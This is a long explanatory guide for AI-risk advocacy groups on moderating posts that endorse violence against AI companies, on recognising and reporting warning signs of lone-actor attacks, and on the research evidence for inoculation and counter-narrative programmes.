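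Samin feared that the few people already willing to attack someone would find each other on LessWrong. He was not very worried that a call for violence would persuade the site's readers. LessWrong is the obvious place to look for others who fear extinction from AI, and some potential targets have security that one person would struggle to defeat. A comment whose author is easy to contact can attract accomplices even if every reply condemns it.

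He also doubted that open debate would bring the benefits Habryka expected. LessWrong automatically limits how often heavily downvoted users can post, so someone who argues for violence may get one comment and little chance to answer the replies. The visible consensus against violence is also weak evidence of what members believe, because prominent members would hide any sympathy for violence to protect their reputations. And if a regular poster did attack someone, everyone who campaigns on AI risk would suffer.

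Samin wanted to allow discussion of violence, but proposed asking whether a sympathetic reader could use a post "as a starting point for action". The test would allow a debate about self-defence against a burglar or an essay on when citizens may revolt against a government, but not a call to kill a particular person. He also suggested special accounts for discussing violence, with moderators checking each post for contact details before it was published, and separate threads where the posting limits didn't apply.

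Habryka replied that he had never meant to allow everything. If someone invited readers to help firebomb an office the next day, he would very likely take the comment down and give the police what he knew about its author. He had already turned off private messages for the user in Samin's screenshot. The only general policy he had set was to allow advocacy of violence in general terms against fairly large groups, and he would decide other cases as they came up. He thought such advocacy was better in the open, where readers can see that nearly everyone rejects it, and why. The people a post threatens also benefit, since they learn of the threat and can take precautions. Samin apologised for misunderstanding the policy but still wanted moderators to remove specific calls for violence, even when nobody was planning anything on the site.

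A second moderator worried that visible deletions would make people think others secretly sympathised with violence. Like the first, he was not concerned that readers would be convinced. He compared demands to delete a bad post to demands to destroy police body camera footage, because the post may be evidence against its author. He also opposed blocking the author from commenting, because he thought it better to let people incriminate or clear themselves.

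One commenter answered that hiding a post from the public is very different from destroying it. Samin agreed and suggested that moderators could keep removed comments for the police and perhaps let established users see them in a log. This would address the problem with evidence that PauseAI had after the attack on Altman's home.

An archive that the public can't see doesn't address suspicions that some users secretly support violence. Suppose a reader wonders whether two or 100 of a site's 2,000 active users support violence, and each supporter has a 1% chance of saying so in a year. If moderators delete all such posts before anyone sees them, the reader learns nothing from a year of silence. If they delete none, the chance of a silent year is 98% with two supporters and 37% with 100. Silence would then be about 2.7 times as likely with two supporters as with 100, which is useful evidence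 but far from proof. Votes may be better evidence, because other users can't see who cast them and a secret supporter risks little by upvoting.

Habryka's approach also relies on features of LessWrong that a chat server lacks. Many LessWrong users enjoy writing long rebuttals, which stay attached to the comment they answer, and votes show what other readers thought. On a chat server at three in the morning, only four people may be online, and one of them may agree with Ruth. By breakfast, two hundred other messages could separate her message from the only good reply.

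### Banning the subject

Stop AI's forum uses the simplest rule, the flat ban on talk of violence that Moreno-Gama asked about. A volunteer can enforce it without judging intentions, and it helps protect the group from accusations of tolerating violent talk. But read literally, it would also forbid members from asking why violence is wrong, and organisers need members to ask that if they want them to understand the reasons for rejecting violence.

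The Effective Altruism Forum also has a broad rule against material that advocates major harm or illegal activities, or that readers may easily perceive as doing so. Its moderators rejected a post asking whether it could be ethical to murder people who eat meat, and banned the author for a month. Two well-known users objected that the question was hypothetical and not a call to action. One added that moral philosophers routinely ask whom it is acceptable to kill to save others.

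Three people who had not been involved in the decision reviewed it. All three thought the forum needed a rule of this kind, but only two thought the post had broken it, and those two disagreed about whether it deserved a ban or a warning. They replaced the ban with a limit of one comment every three days and one post a week, partly because of the author's other behaviour on the site. They also voted two to one against quoting the post, so readers could not judge the decision for themselves. Volunteers on a busy chat server are unlikely to apply the same rule more consistently than these trained reviewers, who disagreed about a single sentence.

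One user defended a clear rule against hypotheticals about murdering any recognisable kind of person. A philosopher can usually make the same point with a nonviolent example, such as a stranger left to drown. Someone else asked whether the rule would also ban discussion of the death penalty, which is relevant to a movement interested in criminal justice reform.

In a separate case, a moderator who posts as brook announced a month-long ban on another user for "promoting violence". A reader replied that the user had described an urge to use violence in a hypothetical situation without advocating that anyone do it. The reader didn't defend the behaviour but thought a public accusation should be accurate. An AI risk group should be especially careful about accuracy because a journalist may one day search for the volunteer's name. "Removed for approving of sabotage" describes Ruth's post more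 precisely and fairly than "promoting violence".

Groups that meet on Discord have less freedom than LessWrong to set their own rules about violent speech. Discord's *Community Guidelines* (2025) prohibit direct, indirect and "suggestive" threats, as well as promoting violence or glorifying people who commit it. Discord can remove a whole server for breaking these rules, so PauseAI could not adopt Habryka's approach there.

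### Removal and rebuttal in an experiment

In the closest experiment to this choice, *Normative change and culture of hate*, Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2018) built an online forum and paid 180 people in Germany to comment on nine pictures about refugees, feminism, gay and transgender rights, and poverty. Each person saw earlier comments that the researchers had selected. One group saw two friendly, two neutral and two hostile comments. For a second group the researchers removed the hostile comments, and for a third they left only the friendly ones. A fourth group saw hostile comments with short replies such as "this is a prejudiced judgment".

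Raters who didn't know which version a participant had seen then scored the new comments from 1 (very friendly) to 9 (very hostile). Removing the hostile comments lowered the average score by 0.39 points. The replies lowered it by 0.14, which could easily be chance. The difference of about a quarter of a point between the two methods could also be chance.

| What participants saw | Participants | Wrote at least one clearly hostile comment |
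|---|---|---|
| Hostile comments left alone | 47 | 11 |
| Hostile comments removed | 46 | 3 |
| Only friendly comments | 42 | 8 |
| Hostile comments with critical replies | 45 | 11 |

Removing clearly hostile comments worked much better than replying to them. Removing neutral comments as well did not help further. People who saw only friendly comments were somewhat more likely to be hostile than people who also saw neutral ones, though that difference may be due to chance.

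These results favour moderators who delete, but several features of the experiment weaken the comparison. Nobody told participants that comments had been removed, so the study could not detect the suspicion that worries LessWrong's moderators. The replies were one-line rebukes, whereas Habryka is counting on detailed arguments and hundreds of votes. The forum with replies also showed fewer friendly comments than the forum with removals, which may have made it feel more hostile. Participants never received replies to their own comments, as Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter note, and someone who expects an argument may hesitate to post.

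*Sanctioning hate*, a 2023 conference paper, found that people who saw others criticise hate speech were more likely to criticise it themselves, apparently because they came to see it as less acceptable. Organisers who want members to speak up when nobody is moderating should therefore let them see others do so.

Both experiments concerned hostility toward groups of people, mainly minorities in the German one. No study has compared these policies for arguments that political violence is justified, let alone in a community whose members mostly oppose it. Nobody has tested whether a visible deletion makes readers suspect secret support or whether rebuttals change the poster's mind, and nobody has measured how often people who favour violence find accomplices on a public forum.

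A small experiment could test how deletions affect readers. Each volunteer would see one of two versions of an invented thread. In one, a notice says that moderators removed a post approving of sabotage. In the other, the post is still there, with heavy downvotes and several rebuttals. Volunteers would then estimate what share of members privately agree with the post. Detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between the two groups' average estimates would take about 100 people per version.

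### What American law allows

The law on violent speech limits what the government may punish, and the *Brandenburg* test for incitement is hard to meet because the lawbreaking must be imminent. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the police had just cleared protesters from a street when a protester said they would take it "later" or "again." The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because, at worst, he was calling for lawbreaking at some indefinite time. Ruth's post doesn't mention a time.

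The law on threats protects people from the fear of violence as well as from violence itself. A "true threat" is a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. The defendant in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, who blocked him repeatedly and became frightened. Colorado's courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must also show at least recklessness, meaning the speaker knew of a substantial risk that others would take his words as a threat and sent them anyway.

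A moderator doesn't have to prove any of this. In *trust & safety*, a series of commentaries on Techdirt, Masnick argues that only governments can censor protected speech, while private parties are choosing what to be associated with. A commenter in 2012 worried that deleting some posts makes a site more legally responsible for the rest. In the United States, Congress largely removed that risk in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. A site is generally not liable for what its users write, whether or not it moderates them. The protection does not cover federal crimes or anything the organisers write themselves.

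The American threshold for incitement is a poor guide to what most groups should remove, although Habryka said it was a helpful one for LessWrong. The threshold is high because the government can imprison people, whereas a moderator can only hide their posts or ban them. A moderator who waits until violence is both imminent and likely has waited too long. Groups with European members also face stricter laws. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to alert the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life.

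### Six sample posts

The invented posts below range from an abstract question to a plan with a named target. The last column shows one way a group could hide posts while keeping a record of them.

| Post | Flat ban, read literally | 2012 proposal | LessWrong in 2026 | Hide and record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Could it ever be right to kill one person to save a billion?" | Ban | Stays | Stays | Stays |
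| 2. "If a country builds a banned data center, other governments should bomb it." | Ban | Unclear | Stays | Stays |
| 3. "I've started to think violence is the only thing left. Am I wrong?" | Ban | Probably stays | Stays, with replies | Stays, and a moderator writes to the author |
| 4. "Anyone who sabotaged the labs would be doing right." | Ban | Moderators may delete it | Probably stays, with replies | Hidden; a notice and the replies stay |
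| 5. "I hope somebody kills" the named head of an AI company | Ban | Moderators may delete it | Case by case | Hidden and recorded |
| 6. "I'm setting fire to" a named company's office "on Friday. Message me if you want to help." | Ban | Moderators may delete it | Removed, probably reported | Hidden, recorded and reported |

The First Amendment almost certainly protects the first four posts from prosecution. It probably protects the fifth too, because hoping for a death is not the same as threatening to cause it, though that could change if the poster kept sending the message to the executive. The sixth announces a crime and asks for help with it, and no forum should leave it up. The fifth and sixth break Discord's rules, and the fourth probably does too.

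The third post is the hardest to handle. It names no target and recommends nothing, so a rule about specific targets would miss it, while a flat ban would expel someone who is asking to be talked out of violence. It should stay up, and somebody should answer it the same day. Moderators also have to distinguish it from taunts like those Mowshowitz collected on X. They can remove such a taunt with little loss, since its author isn't in doubt, but members who read it should still see a reply.

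The policies differ most on the fourth post. On a chat server, hiding it seems better than leaving it up or erasing it. A moderator could replace it with a short notice that a post approving of sabotage was removed because the group rejects all violence. If the rebuttals stay below the notice, readers can still see that people disagreed with the post and why. No study has tested such a notice, but it avoids the suspicion that silent deletion causes and the risk that the post attracts others who feel the same.

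Discord doesn't let a moderator hide a single message, so whoever removes one should first copy it, along with the time, the author's username and the messages around it, which may show that the author was joking or quoting someone else. PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* is a good model for what to do with the copy. Its records contain the person's own words, the action taken and the reason for it, and only a few named people can open them. Chapter leaders must delete their own notes once they have submitted them, and PauseAI keeps records only as long as it needs them. A group that adopts this system should set a date for deleting the record of a post like Ruth's if nothing else happens. Otherwise it will build up a list of people who once wrote something desperate, and that list could leak.

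Members should also know about the records. Samin pointed out that a site can't honestly invite people to share violent thoughts for the sake of debate while quietly passing those posts to the police. People would feel tricked, and cautious members would stop posting. The group's rules can say that members may discuss whether violence is ever right, that moderators will remove posts approving of an attack but keep copies, and that they will report plans and threats.

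## Noticing warning signs and reporting them

A group that promises to report plans and threats will rarely see anything as explicit as a post inviting people to burn down an office on a particular day. More often, a member says something odd and whoever heard it is unsure whether it meant anything. Specialists use the word "leakage" for signs or statements of violent intent that a person gives to others before acting. *Fame Seeking Fixation and Leakage* (2026), a brief from the American research organisation CNA, gives hit lists, manifestos and details of a plan as examples. It also counts vaguer signs, such as an obsessive interest in firearms or in a previous attacker.

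### How often attackers give signs

Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, examined 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone. These people had no common profile. They rarely acted on impulse and often had visible dealings with a wider movement or pressure group. According to figures from the study quoted by Rose and Morrison (2021) in *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists*, others knew about the person's extremist ideology in 79% of cases, family and friends knew that the person intended to commit terrorism in 64%, and somebody knew details of the preparations in 58%.

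British police gave Gill, Corner and colleagues access to files on 49 lone actors for *What do closed source data tell us about lone-actor terrorist behaviour?* In 73.5% of these cases, the person had told others, in speech or writing, that he wanted to hurt people. In 63.3%, a bystander, usually unaware of the plan, had seen some of the preparation, such as the person reading bomb-making manuals at work.

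The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 173 American attacks between 2016 and 2020 in which at least three people were hurt or killed. Of the 180 attackers, 76% had worried somebody or made concerning statements beforehand, and 57% had made somebody fear for their own safety, the attacker's or someone else's. According to the report, 116 of the attackers had behaved in ways that called for an immediate response. Someone in a position to respond had heard about this behavior in 77 of those cases, but not in the other 39.

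Other studies have found lower rates of leakage. Lankford et al. (2019) cite rates of 58% among public mass murderers and 56% among active shooters. In an FBI study of 52 lone offenders, reported by HSToday, somebody knew about the planning or preparation in only a quarter of cases, less than half the share that Gill, Horgan and Deckert found. Gill, Horgan and Deckert's sample included people whom police stopped before they could attack, and someone who tells a friend about his plan is more likely to be stopped.

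Kiowa County Press' *Most mass shooters show warning signs before attacks, study finds* reported that nearly 86% of the perpetrators in a sample of 171 shootings had communicated violent intent, but that figure may not apply to mass shooters in general. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings*, which describes the same project, reports that researchers looked at 332 shootings and identified leakage in 172 of them, or 52%. The sample of 171 may therefore consist of shootings the researchers picked because the perpetrator had leaked something.

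People also leak different things to different audiences. Rose and Morrison studied the court records of 31 people in the United States inspired by Islamic State. They tended to express support for violence publicly in online writing, but were more likely to share their intentions and plans aloud with people they took for fellow supporters. Some of those listeners were undercover FBI agents, which may have affected how much the supporters disclosed. If the pattern holds for AI risk groups, moderators will mostly see opinions, and friends will hear about plans in person or in private chats.

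### Looking back from the attack

All these studies start with attackers and look for earlier signs, so they are open to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. Like Moreno-Gama's messages, they can't show how many other people made the same remarks and never attacked anyone.

*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,108 adults in Britain, the United States and Western Europe. About 23% knew of somebody with an extremist ideology, and 7.8% had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. Of the 706 people the researchers asked directly, 12.8% admitted having expressed a desire to hurt others. At that rate, a server with 1,500 members would have 192 such people.

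The British police files suggest that such statements are about 5.7 times as common among lone actors (73.5 ÷ 12.8). If one member in 1,500 would attack someone, the risk for a member who has said he wants to hurt people would be about one in 260. This estimate is rough because one figure comes from police investigators and the other from an anonymous questionnaire. A risk of that size is enough to justify talking with the member but not calling the police.

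Ordinary survey respondents reported more bereavements, money problems and troubled relationships, all supposed risk factors, in the past year than researchers had recorded for lone actors before their attacks. The lone-actor records, drawn from court files and newspapers, probably miss many private misfortunes, but a moderator still learns little about a member's risk of violence from knowing that they are broke and have just lost a parent.

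Official agencies also have to sort through many harmless signals. The US Capitol Police investigated 14,938 concerning statements, behaviours and communications in 2025, up from 9,474 in 2024, according to the Dreier Roundtable's *Threats against Congress soar in 2025* (2026).

Comparing violent people with others who had also worried the authorities is a better test of warning signs. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* compares 30 American anti-government extremists who had been violent or dangerous with 28 who had committed only nonviolent crimes. The TRAP-18 checklist classified 75.9% of them correctly, whereas labeling everyone violent would have been right for 52%. Leakage (telling others about an intent to attack), planning, identifying with fighters or earlier attackers, and believing that violence was the only option left were all more common in the violent group.

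Leakage doesn't always distinguish attackers from people who only alarm others. Rose and Morrison cite a study that found it in 85% of 111 lone actors, making it the most common of the checklist's 18 indicators. But they also cite a comparison of school shooters with other students who had alarmed people, in which five warning behaviours, not including leakage, were more common among the shooters. The other students had probably come to the school's attention because of something they said. Moderators of an AI risk group will have the same problem, since nearly everyone they worry about will have said something worrying.

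### What threat assessment weighs

Threat assessment means judging from a person's behaviour, not their opinions, whether they are moving toward violence, and then managing that risk. The Secret Service says it doesn't aim to predict who will attack. Assessors gather information about someone who has already caused concern and look for ways to make violence less likely. In 2024 the agency published a guide urging police forces to set up threat assessment units (Barr, 2024, *Secret Service develops guide for state and local law enforcement*). VOA reported that these units would act on threatening behaviour even when nobody had broken a law, and would connect people with help before they turned violent.

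Forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and his colleagues listed the eight warning behaviours used in the TRAP-18 checklist. The important sign is usually a change from how the person behaved before. Each of these behaviours also has an innocent counterpart in an AI risk group.

| Warning behaviour | What it means | What a volunteer might confuse with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | Looking up a company's address for a march |
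| Fixation | A preoccupation that damages the rest of someone's life | Working every evening before a vote |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, or wanting to be like an earlier attacker | Following the news about an attack |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, unrelated to the target | Shouting in a meeting |
| Energy burst | A sudden rise in activity connected with the target | Organising three protests in a month |
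| Leakage | Letting others know of an intent to do harm | A bleak joke |
| Last resort | Desperation, or a belief that only violence is left | Saying that time is short |
| Direct threat | Threatening the target or the police beforehand | An angry letter to an executive |

Planning is the most informative of these warning signs because it distinguishes people preparing for violence from people who only have a grievance. Someone may stay furious with an AI company for years, but if he starts asking where its chief executive lives or how to get a gun, anger alone doesn't explain the change.

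Breaking off ties can also be a warning sign. The Secret Service found that 28 of the 180 attackers had withdrawn from friends or family or become more detached. Eighteen had performed "final acts", such as giving away possessions, and nearly a quarter had sent final messages, including goodbyes and suicide notes. Such behaviour can also mean that a person is at risk of harming himself. Five attackers had seemed calmer or kinder before they struck, so a sudden improvement isn't always reassuring.

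Meloy's list of warning signs leaves out opinions for practical as well as legal reasons. About a quarter of the attackers the Secret Service studied held hateful, conspiratorial or similar beliefs, so a search for extreme beliefs would have missed most of them. Holding or expressing such beliefs is also lawful in the United States. Even a very high estimate of the chance of extinction therefore shouldn't count as a warning sign in an AI risk group.

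Someone can be dangerous without making a specific threat. Few of the attackers who threatened their eventual targets had said when or where they would act, and the Secret Service warns communities not to wait for such details when other signs are present. Ebbrecht (2025) writes in *Lone-Actor Grievance-Fueled Violence* that most angry talk and dark humour online isn't a warning sign. It becomes more worrying when it grows more frequent or intense, or when it coincides with isolation, a personal crisis or contact with violent extremists. Ebbrecht rejects checklists because people with the same troubles can end up very differently, and says that judging a case in context takes a lot of skill, so volunteers should leave it to people with training.

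Even experts find these signs much easier to see after an attack. In *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026) found 72% of the checklist's indicators in the man who attacked a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018, but they already knew what he had done.

### Why friends hesitate

Participants in a study by Williams, Horgan and Evans (2015) thought that friends might be the first to notice that someone is considering violence, perhaps before relatives, clergy or school counsellors. They also said that people hold back mainly because they fear the repercussions. In a second part of the research, people were more reluctant to dissuade a friend when they feared losing the friendship. Those who identified strongly with the friend seemed less willing to step in and worse at recognising the danger. The British Psychological Society stresses that this work was exploratory and that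 the researchers wanted experiments to test it. The findings are a concern for AI risk groups because their members share a fear that few outsiders take seriously.

CNA's *Empowering Bystanders to Report Concerns About Violent Extremism* (2026) summarises interviews that Sara Thompson, Michele Grossman and Paul Thomas conducted with 97 people in Toronto, Calgary and London, Ontario. The researchers described a friend or relative who might be turning to violence and asked what each person would do. Most wanted to learn more and talk to the person themselves before involving anyone else. They would go to the police if they learned of a specific plan or saw a sign of serious danger. Many worried about safety, stigma and damage to the relationship, and expected to feel guilt and fear as well as relief after reporting.

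They also described what would make reporting easier. Most preferred to speak to someone face to face or by phone. They wanted to give their names in confidence, so that someone could call them back, and most wanted to hear whether their report had been taken seriously. They asked for plain information about warning signs and about what happens after a report. They were answering about imagined situations, and people may behave differently when the friend is real, but CNA says the answers agree with earlier studies in Australia, Britain and the United States. Thomas and Grossman also worked on the American study, *Community Reporting Thresholds* (Eisenman, Weine and colleagues, 2022).

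CREST concludes from the British research that people who report someone close to them do so mainly because they care about that person. Public messages encouraging people to report are therefore likely to work better if they focus on safeguarding rather than crime. An AI risk group could tell members, "If you're worried about someone here, call one of us," without mentioning terrorism.

Many people who are worried do something short of reporting. UC Davis' *Concerns About Violence Within Social Networks* (2023) found that 32% of the people whom respondents to its 2020 California survey feared might hurt others were friends. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that 67% of respondents with such a fear had taken steps to protect themselves, such as ending the relationship. Others did nothing because violence seemed unlikely, the matter felt private, or they thought they might make things worse.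 Someone who stops answering a frightening friend may be safer, but nobody else learns why, and the friend has one fewer person to talk to.

### A procedure for volunteers

No one seems to have tested a reporting procedure in an AI risk group, so this procedure combines research on reporting with the Secret Service's advice. It extends the kind of safeguarding protocol PauseAI already has.

The group names two people whom any member can phone about a worry. Having two means that one can answer when the other is unavailable, and that neither has to decide alone what to do. If the worry concerns one of them, or a close friend of one, the other takes it to somebody outside the group. Both contacts promise to keep the caller's name to themselves unless the police or a court needs it, and to ring the caller back within a few days.

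In most cases, whoever knows the member best first checks in with him privately, asking what he meant and, if the answer is unclear, whether he is thinking of hurting himself or anyone else. The group skips this step if an attack seems close, because a call would take time and could lead him to act sooner.

The two contacts keep the same kind of record as they do for a removed post, and separate what they saw from what they guessed. They should also record decisions to do nothing, because a second odd remark means more if somebody can look up the first.

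The decision about the police shouldn't depend on who is on duty that night, so the group can agree on thresholds in advance.

| What the contacts know | What they do |
|---|---|
| An extreme opinion or a bleak forecast, and nothing else | Leave it to ordinary moderation |
| An ambiguous remark, or a marked change in someone | Check in privately that day and write it down |
| Talk of violence as the only way left, along with an assault, a search for a weapon, an interest in where someone lives, or a sudden disappearance | Tell the police that day, even without a date or a named target |
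| A plan that seems close, or a goodbye that suggests one | Call the emergency number at once |

For the situations in the last two rows, the contacts also warn anyone who may be a target. They should tell the police first if time allows, then contact the company's security staff directly, not through a public post. One person should send the warning in writing, quoting the member's own words and stating plainly what is unknown. In Sam Kirchner's case, a single written account would have given every company the same facts.

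Sharing names between groups needs a tighter limit. A safer rule than keeping a shared list of worrying members is that one group's contact may phone another's about a particular person if there is reason to fear for somebody's safety, and may pass on only that person's words and what the group did. A shared list might have joined the fragments that PauseAI and Stop AI each held about Daniel Moreno-Gama, but it could also make harmless people look dangerous. Suppose two groups have 300 members in common and each has warned a tenth of them for a dark remark. Even if the warnings were unrelated, about three people would have been warned by both (300 × 0.1 × 0.1). The real number would be higher, because people who speak bluntly in one group tend to do so in another. A shared list could also leak, and European law gives records of political opinions special protection.

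### One message with two endings

Marek, a fictional member of a local pause group, has come to most meetings for eight months. One Tuesday night, hours after a bill fails, he writes in the group's chat, "Done with letters. On Thursday they'll have to listen to me." He could mean a speech, a sit-in, a suicide or an attack. Ines, one of the group's two contacts, copies the message and the ten before it and calls Colin, the other contact. Neither remembers Marek mentioning violence, but he missed the last two meetings. They ask Jo, who usually gives Marek a lift, to call him that evening.

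In the first version, Marek answers the phone. He has taken Thursday off to read a statement at a public hearing, and is rather offended that anyone thought otherwise. Jo asks anyway whether he has been thinking about hurting anybody. He says no, then says he hasn't slept properly for weeks. Ines writes a three-line note of the call, with a date for deleting it, and tells the member who first pointed out the message that Marek is fine. On Thursday, Jo and Colin go to the hearing and sit behind him.

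In the second version, his phone is off. On Wednesday morning his flatmate tells Jo that he left on Monday, paid his rent to the end of the year and gave her his dog. Another volunteer remembers him asking last week where a certain executive lived and saying that nothing else was going to work.

The message alone meant little, but the new facts raise his risk. Suppose the message puts it at one in 260, as a stated wish to hurt people would. If each of two further signs were ten times as common among attackers as among everyone else, and the signs were independent, the risk would rise to more than one in four. Signs like these tend to occur together in any personal crisis, so the true figure would be lower, but still far too high to wait for Thursday.

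Colin rings the police at half past eight. He reads out the message, gives them the flatmate's number, says that nobody has seen a weapon, and asks whether they can send officers trained to deal with a mental health crisis. Ines phones the executive's company and then emails the same information to its security desk. In the chat she writes only that people are worried about Marek and that anyone who hears from him should ring her.

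That night the police find him in a motel near the company's headquarters. He is unarmed and says he wanted to make the man look him in the face. His sister comes to collect him. Ines and Colin will never learn what he would have done on Thursday, and he may not speak to them again. But they were right to call, given what they knew that morning.

### What reporting costs

There seems to be little research on how often reports like Colin's do harm, so the harms are harder to quantify than the warning signs. A report can bring armed officers to the door of a frightened person who has done nothing. It can also threaten a member's job or visa, or get him detained. Straight Arrow News' *The Secret Service has a new problem* (2026) reports that mental health committals of people suspected of threatening those the agency protects have risen tenfold. Some of those people surely needed care, but the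 figure doesn't show how many. Callers can lower the risk by describing behaviour instead of offering a diagnosis, saying what they don't know, and asking for a crisis team where one exists.

People can also misuse a reporting procedure. Members of AI risk groups quarrel, and someone who has lost a vote may report a rival as dangerous out of resentment. The contacts should therefore ask for first-hand accounts and hear the accused person's side, unless asking for it could put somebody in danger.

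A climate of suspicion may be the most harmful outcome, because members who think every despairing remark will be recorded will stop making such remarks around sensible people. Groups can limit this by publishing their reporting thresholds, keeping opinions out of them, and telling members roughly how many concerns were raised each year and how many went to the police, which should be none in most years.

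People who report a concern may also wrongly assume that it has been dealt with. The young man who killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, had been referred three times to government prevention programmes, according to *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*. Within a week of a call to the police, the contacts should ring back to ask what happened and, if nothing has, pass on anything they have learned since.

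## Conversations, counter-messages and exit programmes

Phoning the police, as Colin did about Marek, makes sense when an attack may be close. Far more members will resemble Ruth, who was mostly tired by the morning after her post about sabotage. Someone like her needs an off-ramp, a way for a person drifting toward violence to turn back. Governments and charities have built off-ramps for people at every stage, from warnings for students who have never met an extremist to years of help for people leaving a violent group. The evidence for these programmes is generally weaker the further a person has gone, because researchers can run large experiments on students but not on people planning attacks.

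### Warnings in advance

Inoculation takes its name from vaccination. People see a weak version of a manipulative argument, with a warning that somebody may use it on them and an explanation of what is wrong with it. This is meant to help them resist the full-strength version.

*Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* reports a British trial of a video warning about three tricks common in extremist YouTube videos, including hasty generalisation and polarisation. According to the Psychonomic Society's *An ounce of prevention is worth a pound of cure*, the 591 participants watched either this video or one about bitcoin and the origin of money, and then a piece of Islamophobic or radical-Islamist disinformation. Only about 25 of them were Muslim, so the trial provides little evidence about the people radical Islamists try to recruit.

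In Kurt Braddock's experiment *Vaccinating Against Hate*, 357 Americans saw either an inoculation message or a control message and then read left-wing or right-wing extremist propaganda. In slides on this work, Braddock (2024) reports that inoculation was linked to people's intention to support the extremist group only indirectly, through two other reactions. People were less willing to support the group if they found it less credible or felt more "reactance", which is irritation at someone who seems to be trying to control what they think.

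Such an indirect effect can be real but tiny. If, to use invented numbers, a warning raised people's irritation with the propagandists by 0.4 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of irritation lowered their willingness to support the group by 0.2, the warning would lower willingness by 0.08 standard deviations (0.4 × 0.2), far too little to detect among 357 people. It is also open to doubt whether irritation lowers willingness at all. Braddock could randomly assign who saw the warning but not who became irritated, and people who are irritated by propaganda may have been unlikely to support the group anyway.

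Other trials measure outcomes further removed from violence. *Active inoculation boosts attitudinal resistance against extremist persuasion techniques* (Saleh, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2024) tested Radicalise, an online game that teaches players how extremist recruiters work. CREST's *A psychological vaccine against misinformation* describes a much larger trial, in which researchers bought YouTube advertising space to show millions of Americans either an inoculation video or a control video. Within a day, YouTube quizzed viewers on whether they could spot the trick the video had explained, such as scapegoating or a false choice between two options, but a person could pass that quiz and still approve of arson. Moreira de Carvalho, Ramos and colleagues published their plan for a systematic review of such work, *Interventions Targeting Misinformation, Disinformation and Malinformation for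 Reducing and Countering Violent Extremism*, only in June 2026.

An AI risk group could inoculate newcomers against the taunt that anyone who really feared extinction would be violent. A welcome message might read, "Sooner or later somebody will tell you that you don't really believe this unless you're willing to hurt people. Some of them are trolls, and some want us to look dangerous. You can be terrified of AI and still refuse to hurt anyone." A newcomer who has read this is more likely to be annoyed by the taunt than ashamed. Braddock found similar results whether the warning came from a researcher or a former extremist, so a group that knows no reformed attackers can probably write its own warning. The main risk is that the message introduces the taunt to people who would never have heard it, though anyone who argues about AI on X probably will.

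The message should warn about the taunt, not the fear of AI. Members who learn to recognise false choices and scapegoats will also find some on their own group's posters, and organisers should be ready to take those posters down.

### Counter-narratives

A counter-narrative challenges a violent movement's story, usually after people have had a chance to hear it. In a Campbell Collaboration review, *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation*, Carthy, Doody and colleagues (2020) found 19 studies that compared a counter-narrative with something else. Twelve of them assigned people at random.

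Overall, the messages had a small effect on risk factors for violence. For example, showing people a member of a disliked group who defied the stereotype reduced hostility toward that group. But the few results on intention to act violently were discouraging. The review's plain-language summary describes them as "no effect" in its heading and as inconclusive evidence further down. The second description is more accurate because there is so little data.

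Carthy and colleagues' participants were mostly university and high school students, and most of the stories tested described another group as an enemy. An AI risk group could still borrow the approach that worked, for instance by inviting an AI company engineer who takes the risk of extinction seriously to speak at a meeting. The messages also reduced "realistic threat", the sense that another group endangers one's own. An AI risk group can't honestly aim for that effect, because it would mean persuading members that AI is less dangerous than the organisers think.

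A message can also fail with its intended audience. Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues (2020), in *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, randomly gave 886 American Muslims one of nine short texts against Islamic State or a neutral text about political systems. The nine texts combined three speakers (the US government, an imam or a defector from Islamic State) with three arguments (the suffering the group had caused, its leaders' lies and greed, or a verse of the Quran). On average, people who read one of the nine supported Islamic State slightly less than those who read the neutral text. The most effective text, in which the defector called the leaders power-hungry liars, lowered support by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

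The results were worse for people with a high "need for closure", who want firm answers and dislike uncertainty, a trait that earlier research had linked to extremism. Among them, Bélanger and colleagues found that five of the nine texts backfired: all three that quoted the Quran, and the two about suffering in which the speaker was the imam or the defector. The texts about lying leaders did not backfire. Bélanger and colleagues attributed the failures to reactance, the same irritation that seemed to help in Braddock's experiment, where it was aimed at the extremists rather than at the people warning against them.

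There are several reasons to doubt the backfire. The study measured need for closure with two questions, one of which was whether people enjoy "a clear and structured mode of life", as many harmless people do. It also compared all nine texts with the same group of roughly 89 people, who had read the neutral text. In that group, people with a high need for closure tended to support Islamic State less than others did. If that was a fluke, it would have made every text seem to backfire. The answers are also odd. Average support for Islamic State was 3.03 out of 7 in a sample where half the people had a postgraduate degree, and support rose with education. Careless or joking answers, which Westwood and colleagues found in other surveys of support for violence, could produce figures like these.

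Evidence from real counter-messaging campaigns doesn't settle whether they work. The Jackson School of International Studies' *JSIS Cybersecurity Report* examined four and found no evidence that any had reduced extremist behaviour. For two of them, there was no evidence that they had even reached the right people. Speckhard and Ellenberg (2020) described 16 Facebook campaigns built on videos in which Islamic State insiders denounce the group, and concluded only that the figures "possibly suggest" a change for the better.

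Bélanger and colleagues advise choosing the audience carefully and perhaps talking to people one at a time. Carthy and Sarma (2021), in *Countering Terrorist Narratives*, tested a related idea, a counter-narrative that gives the person an active part. With 150 participants in four groups, the study was likely to detect only large differences, of around 0.65 standard deviations or more. The idea is still reasonable, because people are less likely to resent a conclusion they have reached themselves.

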